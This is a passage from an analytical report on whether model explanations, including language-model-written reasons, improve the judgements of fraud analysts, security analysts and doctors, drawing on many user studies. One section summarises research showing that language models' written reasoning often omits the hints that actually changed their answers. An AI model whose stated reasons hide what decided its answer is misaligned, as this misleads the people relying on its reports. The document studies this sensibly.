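Much of the time saved by the score seems to have come from fewer escalations, which fell from 5.9% to 2.2% of payments. At ten minutes per escalation, that saves about 22 seconds per payment. If the published averages include this ten-minute penalty, as the paper's discussion implies, the analysts' own decisions became only about 6 seconds faster. On the same assumption, SHAP added about 10 seconds to their own decisions and another 6 through extra escalations.

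The analysts nevertheless said they were sure of their decision more often with real explanations (27% to 36% of the time) than with the score alone (24%). They also rated the quality of the information more highly. Both ratings fell when the explanations used random or irrelevant features, so the analysts could tell sensible explanations from silly ones, but this did not affect how well they decided.

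In interviews afterwards, one analyst said they stopped using explanations that made no sense and worked faster as a result. Another carefully read and double-checked each explanation. The analysts wanted to know whether the highlighted features matched their team's past decisions and how often similar explanations had been right. One suggested putting everything important in a single window to avoid scrolling.

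### Why the two fraud studies disagree

Jesus and colleagues found that the score made analysts worse, while Amarasinghe and colleagues found that it made them better. The different shares of fraud in the two studies cannot explain this by arithmetic alone, because the rate of catching frauds is calculated only among frauds, and the rate of declining genuine payments only among genuine payments. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a decision to decline, which measures how well an analyst tells frauds from genuine payments, whatever the share of fraud.

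With the payment details alone, this ratio was similar in the 2021 study (2.3) and the 2022 study (2.6). With the score, it was 1.3 in 2021 and 4.1 in 2022. The very poor performance with the score in 2021 therefore needs explaining. It comes from only 200 payments, so some of it may be bad luck. Amarasinghe and colleagues also suggest that analysts who expect few frauds judge less well when half of the cases are fraudulent.

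The later study describes the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to, since neither showed that explanations significantly improved the decisions of analysts who already had the model's score.

The experiment was too small to settle whether explanations change the share of frauds caught. With a fraud rate of 15%, 500 payments contain only about 75 frauds. The share caught fell from 49% with the score to about 39% with explanations, a difference of roughly eight frauds that could easily be chance. A real loss or gain of that size would matter a good deal to a retailer.

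Three analysts are also a small sample, although they were the retailer's whole team for this work. The researchers couldn't assign different people to different displays, so they randomised the payments and took all three analysts through the stages in the same order. Practice may have improved the later results, or boredom may have worsened them. Among the explanations, the analysts saw SHAP first and the placebo lists last, and the researchers suspect that the analysts had got better at ignoring explanations by then.

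The study is also limited because the analysts saw only cases on which the model was unsure. A score between 500 and 617 is weak evidence either way, and an explanation of it is likely to list some features that point towards fraud and others that point away from it. The results may not apply to an alert like the one on the laptop, where the model returned 0.97 and the analyst has to work out whether it is one of the many confident mistakes. Amarasinghe and colleagues also think that the model was picking up the same signals as the analysts. If so, explanations could give the analysts little new information.

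### Spam filters and security analysts

Smith and colleagues describe the first user study in Sandia's SAGE project, an online experiment that resembles the work of a security team. Two hundred people recruited on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform judged whether each of 80 emails was spam. They saw the sender, the subject line, whether the email had a link, photo or attachment, and a model's prediction. For most emails they also saw a SHAP explanation, which showed three or seven features in a table or a graph. The model was right 50% of the time for some participants and 88% for others.

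Explanations made no difference to overall accuracy. With the poor model, people were right 57% of the time without an explanation and 57% to 58% with one. With the good model, accuracy was 73% without an explanation and 72% to 74% with one. The longest table, with seven features, slowed people down.

When the good model wrongly passed a spam email as harmless, people were best at noticing the mistake without an explanation, and three of the four explanation displays made them significantly worse at it. The averages don't show this result, which should worry a security team because missed attacks are usually the most harmful mistakes in this field. However, each participant saw only one such email per display, and the researchers created the mistakes by reversing a correct verdict while keeping its features. A model's genuine mistakes might come with different-looking explanations.

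Participants also seemed unable to tell the models apart. Their average trust scores out of 40 were 29.4 for the model that was right half the time and 29.2 for the one that was right 88% of the time. They followed each model on about three quarters of the emails. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, and they never saw the text of an email, so they had little chance to notice the difference.

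The SAGE project then moved to Sandia's own security team, whose analysts rarely opened the explanations. The researchers had hoped to run controlled field experiments there, but over about six months they had to change the design so much that they ended up with new research questions. Other tools automatically removed the easy cases before they reached these analysts. The one analyst who answered the questionnaire strongly agreed that the explanation showed how the model worked, but strongly disagreed that it showed how accurate the model was.

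Smith and colleagues warn in their summary that explanations may lead users to accept both false alarms and missed attacks. Their evidence comes from the online workers and covers only missed spam.

### Larger experiments with doctors

Medicine is the best source of larger samples because hospitals employ many people who make the same kind of judgement. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the model's predictions and 231 not to, according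 to The Hospitalist.

Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one. Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with the standard model's predictions and explanations than without any help. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce this loss. The explanations were images from which clinicians could, in principle, have seen that the model was relying on the wrong thing. However, Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research* reported that they did not help clinicians recognise the biased models.

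The 4.4-point gain includes the effect of the predictions themselves, so it doesn't measure what the explanations added. Based on the two results, if a hospital used the standard model for most cases and a biased one for the rest, the losses would cancel the gains once the biased model handled about 28% of cases (4.4 / 15.7). A hospital that relies on doctors to catch a biased model by looking at its explanations is therefore taking a considerable risk.

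*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. A local explanation pointed to the part of the image behind the advice, and a global one showed similar images from past cases. Each of the 220 physicians judged eight cases. Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?* reports that 132 of them were radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* describes the source of the advice as a simulated assistant that performed about as well as experts in the field.

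The type of explanation affected both the physicians' accuracy and their trust in the advice, even when they were not aware of it. When the advice was correct, they did better with local explanations than with global ones. A marked region may have helped them see the abnormality, or it may have led them to accept the advice with less thought. In a statement from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study, co-author Paul Yi warned radiologists against relying too much on the computer because it is not always right.

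The clearest evidence that explanations can help experts comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024). Radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays with either a black-box model or an explainable one. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on diseased and healthy patients, was 79.1% with the black-box model and 83.8% with the explainable one. The difference has a 95% interval of 1.1 to 8.3 percentage points and hardly depended on how long the radiologists had worked or how quickly they decided.

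Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the explanations did not help the radiologists find more lesions. If that figure is the accuracy on diseased patients, accuracy on healthy patients must have risen from about 68% to 77% with explanations. The radiologists with explanations were apparently better at rejecting false alarms, which is the improvement analysts need for most alert queues.

Other experts gained less. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. Adding the map produced one extra correct answer for every five surgeons, a difference that was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having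 a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated explanations highly, but it did not measure their decisions.

Some medical studies that seem to favour explanations did not test predictions alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a 2018 study in which five anaesthetists used a model with SHAP explanations to judge the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. The anaesthetists did better with the system than without it, but the predictions alone might have helped them as much.

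### Expertise and time pressure

An explanation may help less experienced professionals more because they have more to gain from good advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) tested physicians with different levels of expertise on eight chest X-rays, with or without marks that showed where to look. The benefit appeared among those who were not specialists in the task. But all the advice was correct, so a physician who followed it blindly would have done very well. Non-specialists may also be the most easily persuaded by a marked X-ray when the advice is wrong, which this experiment couldn't have detected.

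The fraud studies had only three analysts, all experienced, so they could not test the effect of experience. Those analysts also worked under less pressure than usual. One said the experiment allowed far more time per payment than the real job, and at least some of them checked the explanations against the payment details, which they might not do on an ordinary day. For the laptop team, 16 extra seconds on each of 1,094 alerts would add up to almost five hours. Decisions would have to improve enough to justify that time, which the analysts might otherwise use to phone the owners of suspicious laptops.

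How much speed matters can change from week to week. The fraud analysts said that managers often tell them what to aim for, and that the criteria for a quick decision differ between a normal week and Black Friday. Analysts could therefore find the same explanation useful in a normal week but a nuisance during a busy one.

### Base rates and the cost of errors

Better accuracy on harmless cases prevents more unnecessary interventions when harmless cases are more common. Suppose a security team's explanations worked as well as those in the radiology experiment, leaving detection at 90.4% and raising accuracy on harmless cases from 68% to 77%. Among the 95 real attacks and 999 false alarms, the analysts would still act on about 86 attacks, but needless interruptions would fall from about 320 to 230. In a clinic where half of the patients are ill, the same improvement would spare only about 9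 of every 200 patients an unnecessary follow-up.

Whether a change in judgement is an improvement depends on how much each kind of error costs. In the 2022 fraud study, analysts who saw LIME's explanations declined fewer genuine payments than those who saw only the score (8% against 12%), but they also caught fewer frauds (39% against 49%). If these differences were real, and frauds and genuine payments had the same average value, the explanations would save the retailer money only when a missed fraud costs less than about 1.7 times the payment. The analysts estimated that it costs 3 times the payment. The ratio might be below 1.7 for a shop that sells cheap downloads, but it is almost certainly far higher for a company that leaves an attacker on its network.

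### Repeated exposure

Most experiments last a few hours, but an analyst may use the same tool for years. She might learn when its explanations are worth reading, or stop looking at them. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them medical. Only 51 dealt with changes of this kind.

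They separate the effect of a tool on someone who has used it all along into two parts:

overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the change in performance when a person first gets help, and the habituation effect is the difference that earlier use makes. Suppose an explanation distracts analysts on the first day and lowers their accuracy by 2 points, but after three months they have learned to use it and are 3 points more accurate than they would be without it. The immediate effect is −2 points and the habituation effect is +5. A one-day experiment would lead the company to reject a useful tool. Explanations can also help at first and lower accuracy later, if analysts start by reading them carefully but come to accept them without question.

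Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, the difference between people who lose the tool after using it and people who never had it. If analysts have stopped looking up domains themselves because the explanation always mentions them, they will be less accurate when the tool fails.

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all of these by randomly assigning people to have the tool throughout, never have it, start using it at different times, or stop at different times. A fraud team of three is too small for this, but a bank or security company with several dozen analysts could test explanations this way, provided that every analyst still has the model's score. The analysts would also need to learn how their cases turned out. The fraud analysts normally get regular feedback, including examples of their own mistakes, but they got none during the experiment.

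## Do written explanations from language models help more?

Most explanations in the experiments so far were lists of features, rules or highlighted images. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can explain a classifier's decision in ordinary sentences, adapt the explanation to the reader and answer follow-up questions. People like these explanations and tend to follow them, but the explanations have made people more accurate in only a few experiments.

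Language models take part in explanations in three different ways, and these give the analyst different things to check.

| What the language model does | Example for the laptop alert | What the analyst can check the text against |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords another classifier's attributions | "The new domain contributed most to the score" | The original attributions, which may themselves be unfaithful |
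| Classifies the event and gives its own reasons | "This is an attack, because invoices rarely need scripts" | The event's record and her own knowledge, but not how the model reached its verdict |
| Gathers evidence and cites it | "The domain is three days old, according to this registry entry" | The registry entry |

### Putting attributions into words

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that turn SHAP output into prose. Explingo uses one language model to write the text and another to grade its accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The text did particularly well on accuracy and completeness. With the other system, XAIStories, general users found the prose more convincing than the SHAP output in 93% of cases. Their understanding of the model's reasoning also tended to improve greatly,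 but their agreement with its decisions did not change.

Rewording can therefore help people read an attribution, but it cannot supply information the attribution leaves out. For the packed program, SHAP gives 0.45 to packing and 0.35 to memory writes. "Packing accounts for more than half of the suspicion" matches those numbers, although packing alone adds only 0.2 to the score. "The program is suspicious because it combines the two" also matches them and is right, but a language model that saw only the attributions would be guessing, and an analyst couldn't tell which sentence was misleading.

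Follow-up questions make this problem worse. After their demonstrations to security analysts, Suh and colleagues suggested that a conversation with a language model might clear up the confusion that SHAP and LIME had caused. They also warned that if a user asked how the classifier reached its decision when nobody knows, the language model might invent an answer to satisfy her. They tested neither idea. The risk would be smaller if the language model could rerun the classifier with an older domain and report the new score, because the analyst could check the answer.

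### Plain, persuasive and propagandistic reasons

Marusich and colleagues also tested whether a language model's own reasons improve people's decisions. They recruited 320 people online. Half predicted whether high-school students would pass a class, and half judged whether people in US census data earned more than $108,000 a year. Everyone saw a table of facts about each person and a prediction from GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. GPT-4o was right about 67% to 69% of the time for students and 72% to 76% for incomes.

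A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The rest also saw reasons written by GPT-4o in a neutral style, a persuasive style, or a style full of "propaganda and logical fallacies". For example, the neutral text described one student's moderate family relationships as no apparent hindrance, while the propaganda text described them as a stable support system. Participants judged 20 cases each, rated their confidence, and learned the correct answer after every case.

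| What participants saw | Participants more accurate than the model |
|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 24 of 80 (30.0%) |
| Prediction and neutral reasons | 25 of 80 (31.2%) |
| Prediction and persuasive reasons | 18 of 80 (22.5%) |
| Prediction and propaganda | 19 of 80 (23.8%) |

Average accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups (p = 0.44), and neither the neutral nor the persuasive reasons noticeably changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Participants followed the model more often when they saw neutral reasons than when they saw the prediction alone (p = 0.03). This reliance was weaker with the persuasive text and tapered off with the propaganda, although Marusich and colleagues had expected it to grow with persuasiveness.

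People who saw only the prediction followed the model noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With reasons, people followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase for wrong ones was as large as for right ones, sometimes larger. Equal increases should still improve accuracy slightly when the model is usually right. If the model is right 70% of the time, and people accept 5 more of every 100 right predictions and 5 more of every 100 wrong ones, their accuracy rises by 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

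A smaller share of people beat the model after reading persuasive text, but this is only weak evidence of an effect. The differences in the table are not statistically significant, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. Each participant also received a random selection of cases, so some competed against a model that happened to do badly on their cases. The propaganda group took longest to answer, even though timing began only once the whole text had appeared.

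The reasons may have failed to help because they mostly restated and interpreted facts in the table. Guo, Ustun and Hullman's proposition implies that such text can help only someone who has trouble working out what the facts mean. GPT-4o was not especially good at working this out either. Newer models might do better. Marusich and colleagues regenerated the explanations with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found broadly similar patterns in tone and persuasiveness, but they did not show the new text to participants.

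### Radiologists and law-school questions

Radiologists gained more from written reasons. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. The radiologists typed a diagnosis after seeing a short case description and one or two scans. One group had no help. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

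| Help from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | Followed GPT-4 when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The group shown GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning was 7.2 percentage points more accurate than the group shown only its diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). But GPT-4 also diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 otherwise. One more correct diagnosis from GPT-4 could raise a group's accuracy by as much as 5 points, so the written reasoning may have contributed much less than 7.2.

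Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation's format from the effect of GPT-4's correctness. In a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning (p = 0.016). The researchers then looked only at cases where GPT-4 was correct in all three formats or wrong in all three. On those cases, radiologists were 89.6% accurate with the diagnosis alone, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the ranked list, and the reasoning had no significant effect. The researchers point out that this restriction removes cases in which the help mattered more.

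The researchers attribute the gain to radiologists being better able to judge when to overrule GPT-4. Their figures support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked list, which often led radiologists into error, but not when it is compared with the diagnosis alone. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with or without the reasoning. They followed right diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the reasoning was correct and 94.0% when it was not, so they don't seem to have used the quality of the reasoning to test the diagnosis. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so none of the formats achieved complementary performance.

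The LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues is a better example of people catching mistakes. The model was right on 60% of the questions. Participants who saw a language model's reasons accepted 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. These written reasons raised accuracy by 24 points, while explanations by human experts raised it by only 7.

The difference probably came from the task. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can follow an argument line by line and notice where it goes wrong. An argument based on a student's home life can't settle whether he will pass a class. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, people who read written reasons corrected only 16.2% of the model's mistakes. Most security alerts fall in between. An analyst can check a claim about what a command does, but she can't tell from the alert alone whether the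 IT department authorised it.

### True details in support of a wrong answer

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) found that doctors were more likely to accept wrong advice when it came with a written explanation than with a saliency map. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays. The model's suggested findings were right 70% of the time and came with no explanation, a saliency map, a written explanation, or both a map and text. The text came from a model trained on hospital radiology reports.

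The four displays did not differ significantly when averaged over all cases. When the suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with a saliency map alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Yet they ranked the text version highest on average and the map lowest. They also believed that the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

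Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. When the suggestion was wrong but the explanation was mostly correct, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the suggestion than when they saw no explanation. Checking each statement would not have protected them, because the statements were largely true even though the conclusion was wrong. The same can happen on the laptop, where "the domain is three days old and the command is unusually long" is true whether the cause is an attack or a new invoicing macro.

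Language models also get details wrong. For *Deciphering Diagnoses* (2023), Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov of the Russian bank Sber's AI laboratory asked three experienced doctors to assess generated text that linked patients' complaints to diagnoses. The doctors found possible errors in 5% to 30% of the outputs, depending on the test. The text still made them agree with the given diagnoses significantly more often.

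### Stated reasons and real reasons

A language model produces its reasons as it does any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so they need not match whatever determined the verdict. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that asking a model to explain itself is not enough to guarantee a faithful explanation.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation includes what influenced its answer by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

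Miles Turpin and his colleagues used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. Such influences lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude by up to 36 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Of 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, only one mentioned the influence.

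Later models write out long reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can still leave out what influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint on average 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

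These figures may exaggerate the problem, because a model can use a simple hint without writing out any reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2025 that when hints were too complicated to use without written reasoning, that reasoning nearly always showed how the model had used them. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but they do show that detailed reasoning can leave out what decided the answer.

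An omission of this kind can lead an analyst to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the record of the laptop alert includes a colleague's note, "probably the new macro", and a language model calls the event harmless because of the note but cites only the ordinary working hours. The analyst then asks the colleague, hears the same opinion and treats it as independent support. In security, the hidden influence may even come from the attacker, who writes some of the text the model reads.

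### Reasons or sources

An analyst can check retrieved evidence without relying on the model's honesty or self-knowledge. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared such evidence with written explanations. Eighty online workers, split into groups of 16, judged whether difficult claims were true. One group saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, and another saw an explanation ChatGPT wrote from the same paragraphs.

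| What people saw | Accuracy | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

The explanation saved a minute and a half per claim without lowering average accuracy, but people who read a wrong one did worse than those with no help. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so people would have been slightly more accurate if they had always agreed with it. Showing the paragraphs alongside the explanation reduced overreliance, but people were no more accurate than with the paragraphs alone.

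Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar pattern with 162 members of the public. Participants checked facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife, and 30% of the facts were wrong. They could consult the full article, three retrieved passages, or a language model's explanation. The last two columns of the table are not in the paper. They are estimates based on its accuracy and acceptance figures.

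| What people could consult | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Seconds per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | 45.8 | 91% | 74% |
| Retrieved passages | 83.1% | 64.7% | 33.0 | 84% | 81% |
| Explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | 25.4 | 98% | 40% |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but people who read explanations missed many more errors. In the laptop queue, where most alerts are false, an analyst with the same rates would act on about 93 of the 95 real attacks after reading explanations, but also on about 590 of the 999 false alarms. With retrieved passages, she would act on about 80 attacks and 190 false alarms.

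The comparison put the explanations at a disadvantage because Irons and colleagues had instructed the language model to justify every answer, right or wrong, but had told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it was right or wrong. A model that did check for mistakes might have produced better explanations. The explanations did the most harm when the answer was a list or a summary, which takes more work to check than a place name.

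Other papers also provide evidence that sources are valuable. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found in a fact-checking experiment that the underlying evidence mattered most to participants, with or without an explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim when the evidence was one click away. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites another study in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could verify reduced overreliance.

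Citations can mislead too, if people only glance at them or misjudge what they show. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested an assistant that answered questions about skin diseases and cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered each question alone, then saw the assistant's answer and sources. They judged whether the sources supported that answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

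| Situation | No source seemed to support the assistant | At least one source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, assistant right: switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Physician right, assistant wrong: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Finding a source that seemed to support the assistant's answer was weak evidence that the answer was right. Based on the paper's figures for 192 questions, physicians found such a source for about 85% of the assistant's right answers and 46% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Switching to the assistant's answer was still usually sensible, because the assistant was right far more often than not. If only 8.7% of an assistant's alerts were right, support of this strength would raise the probability that an alert was right to just 15%.

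The physicians' reliance may not have been due to the citations alone. Every physician saw both the answer and the citations, and someone who already finds an answer convincing may more readily see support for it in a source. Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw the answer without sources, so their 11.8-point gain does not measure what the citations added. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) tested retrieved text as an aid for an expert. The text made a radiologist substantially more accurate, but only one radiologist was tested, and the gain was not significant on a second set of questions.

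### Assistants in security operations

Security analysts appear to use language models mainly to understand evidence. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh et al., 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts made over ten months. Most were requests for help interpreting technical data, such as commands, or improving written reports. Conversations usually lasted one to three turns, and the analysts made the important decisions themselves. The study does not show whether the assistant made analysts more accurate.

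The best-known measurements of accuracy and time come from Microsoft's randomised trials of Security Copilot, its assistant for security teams. Microsoft reported that novices were 44% more accurate and 26% faster with the assistant, while experienced analysts were 7% more accurate and 22% faster. The trials compared people with and without the whole assistant on set tasks, so they do not show how much its explanations contributed or how it would perform in a queue of mostly false alarms. Microsoft also had an interest in the result because it sells the product.

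Interpreting commands is a good use for a language model, because the analyst often cannot read a command unaided but can check the translation. For example, she can check an explanation that an encoded command downloads a file from the new domain by running an ordinary decoder and reading the output, but she has no comparable way to check a verdict that the event is malicious.

Letting the analyst ask for help when she needs it also saves reading time. GPT-4's step-by-step explanations in the radiology experiment averaged 189 words. At that length, explanations for all 1,094 alerts would total more than 200,000 words and take about 14 hours to read at 240 words a minute.

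## What goes wrong when people combine a model's output with their own evidence?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why most explanations fail to make people more accurate. People may give the model's output the wrong weight, or settle on its answer before they look at the case. They may accept an answer just because it comes with an explanation. Checking an explanation may take more effort than it seems worth, and some explanations only repeat what people already know. An organisation needs to know which of these problems it has, because a remedy for one can make another worse.

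### Giving the model the wrong weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how 227 professional radiologists combined a model's predictions with their own reading of chest X-rays. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or a follow-up. They always saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also saw the patient's clinical history, the model's probabilities, or both. The radiologists knew that the model used only the X-ray. Because many of these conditions have no definitive test, the researchers treated the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the true answer.

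The radiologists got the model's probabilities without any explanation, so the study measured how they combined those probabilities with their own evidence. Explanations are supposed to improve that step, but the study did not test whether they do.

The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions narrowed the gap between their estimates and the model's by 18%, but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. A formula that combined a radiologist's unaided estimate with the model's prediction did better than the model alone, so the radiologists had useful information that they failed to benefit from.

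To find out why, the researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal user of Bayes' theorem. They wrote the odds form in logarithms and added two weights:

log(posterior odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

For an ideal radiologist, the weights b and d are both 1, and the likelihood ratio accounts for what she has already seen in the X-ray. Estimating the weights required each radiologist to judge the same patient with and without the prediction. One group of 33 radiologists therefore assessed 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. Another 35 assessed 50 patients, first without the prediction and then with it.

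In the best-fitting version of the formula, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and the radiologists treated the prediction as independent of their own reading. They therefore gave the model too little weight relative to their own reading, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect, and ignored the overlap between two readings of the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist's own reading gives a 30% chance of disease, and the model's prediction is ten times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one. If the prediction rests on evidence separate from what she saw, the chance of disease is 81%. If it rests only on the same shadow she saw, the chance is still 30%. With the estimated weights, she would say 46% in both cases, which is much too low in the first and too high in the second. Telling her to trust the model more would correct the first error but make the second worse.

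The researchers also sorted the radiologists' assessments by how someone who ignores the overlap would revise them. In the table, error is the gap between the reported probability and the true answer, which is 0 or 1.

| Revision by someone who ignores the overlap | Share of assessments | Observed change in error | Change for an ideal radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
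| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The gains and losses nearly cancel, so the average did not move. An ideal radiologist would have reduced her error in every row, by about 0.08 overall. The typical error was 0.22.

A moderate prediction can push someone in the wrong direction. If 10% of patients have a condition and the model gives a patient 30%, the prediction looks like evidence of disease. But a radiologist who sees a shadow that usually makes the model return 70% should find 30% reassuring. Radiologists did get worse when the model's predictions were uncertain, and better when it confidently predicted that an abnormality was absent.

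The fitted formula gets the direction of each effect right but not its size. For the middle row of the table, it gives an increase in error of 0.001, but the observed increase was 0.032, so the radiologists probably made other mistakes. Results also varied between radiologists, and 48% of them improved with the model's help. The specialists' consensus may also be wrong, although the main results held under several other definitions of the true answer. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the model alone, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes.

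Ignoring overlap could also be why explanations sometimes lead people to accept wrong answers. A written explanation of the laptop alert might mention the new domain and the long command, which the analyst has already noticed. If she treats the explanation as further support, she counts those facts twice. This is a conjecture, because the radiologists weren't shown explanations, but it would explain why the doctors agreed with wrong findings more often when the text contained mostly true details.

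### Seeing the verdict first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It may contribute to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over other evidence. Analysts who work through a queue of alerts are exposed to anchoring in every case, because they open only cases that a classifier has already flagged.

Passport gates create the same situation, because software compares the traveller's face with the passport photograph and an officer supervises the result. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) imitated this in three experiments. People judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with the label "same" or "different" already on the screen. Most labels were right, but people judged the faces less accurately when the label was wrong.

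That result could occur even if they gave the labels the right weight. Suppose the labels are right 90% of the time, a person's own impression is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and half of the pairs match. If the label reads "same" but the faces look different to the person, the odds are 9 to 4 that the label is right. She should follow it, even though she will then be wrong whenever the label alone is wrong. To demonstrate anchoring, an experiment has to vary the order in which people see the label and the faces while keeping the information the same.

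In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and his colleagues tested whether when people see a model's output affects how far they follow it. Some of the 19 veterinary radiologists in the study saw the model's findings at the start, and others had to record a provisional answer before seeing them. Those who answered first agreed with the model less often, whether it was right or wrong, so answering first did not make them better at picking out its mistakes.

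People can also anchor on their own answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. People switched to the model's answer in only 34% of the disagreements where the model was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of those where they were right.

The model was right in roughly 21 of every 34 disagreements, so always switching to its answer would have been correct in about 62% of them. People ended up with the correct answer in about 52%. Berger and colleagues attribute the shortfall to people relying too little on the model and being poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. We can't conclude from their data that anchoring made people reluctant to switch, because they may also have had good reasons for their own answers.

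Anchoring on the model's prediction is unlikely to explain the errors of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study. Most of the radiologists saw the prediction together with the X-ray, while one group first gave an estimate without the prediction. The researchers found no evidence that the order affected the quality of the diagnoses, and the radiologists mainly tended to give the model too little weight.

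### Reasons as a sign of competence

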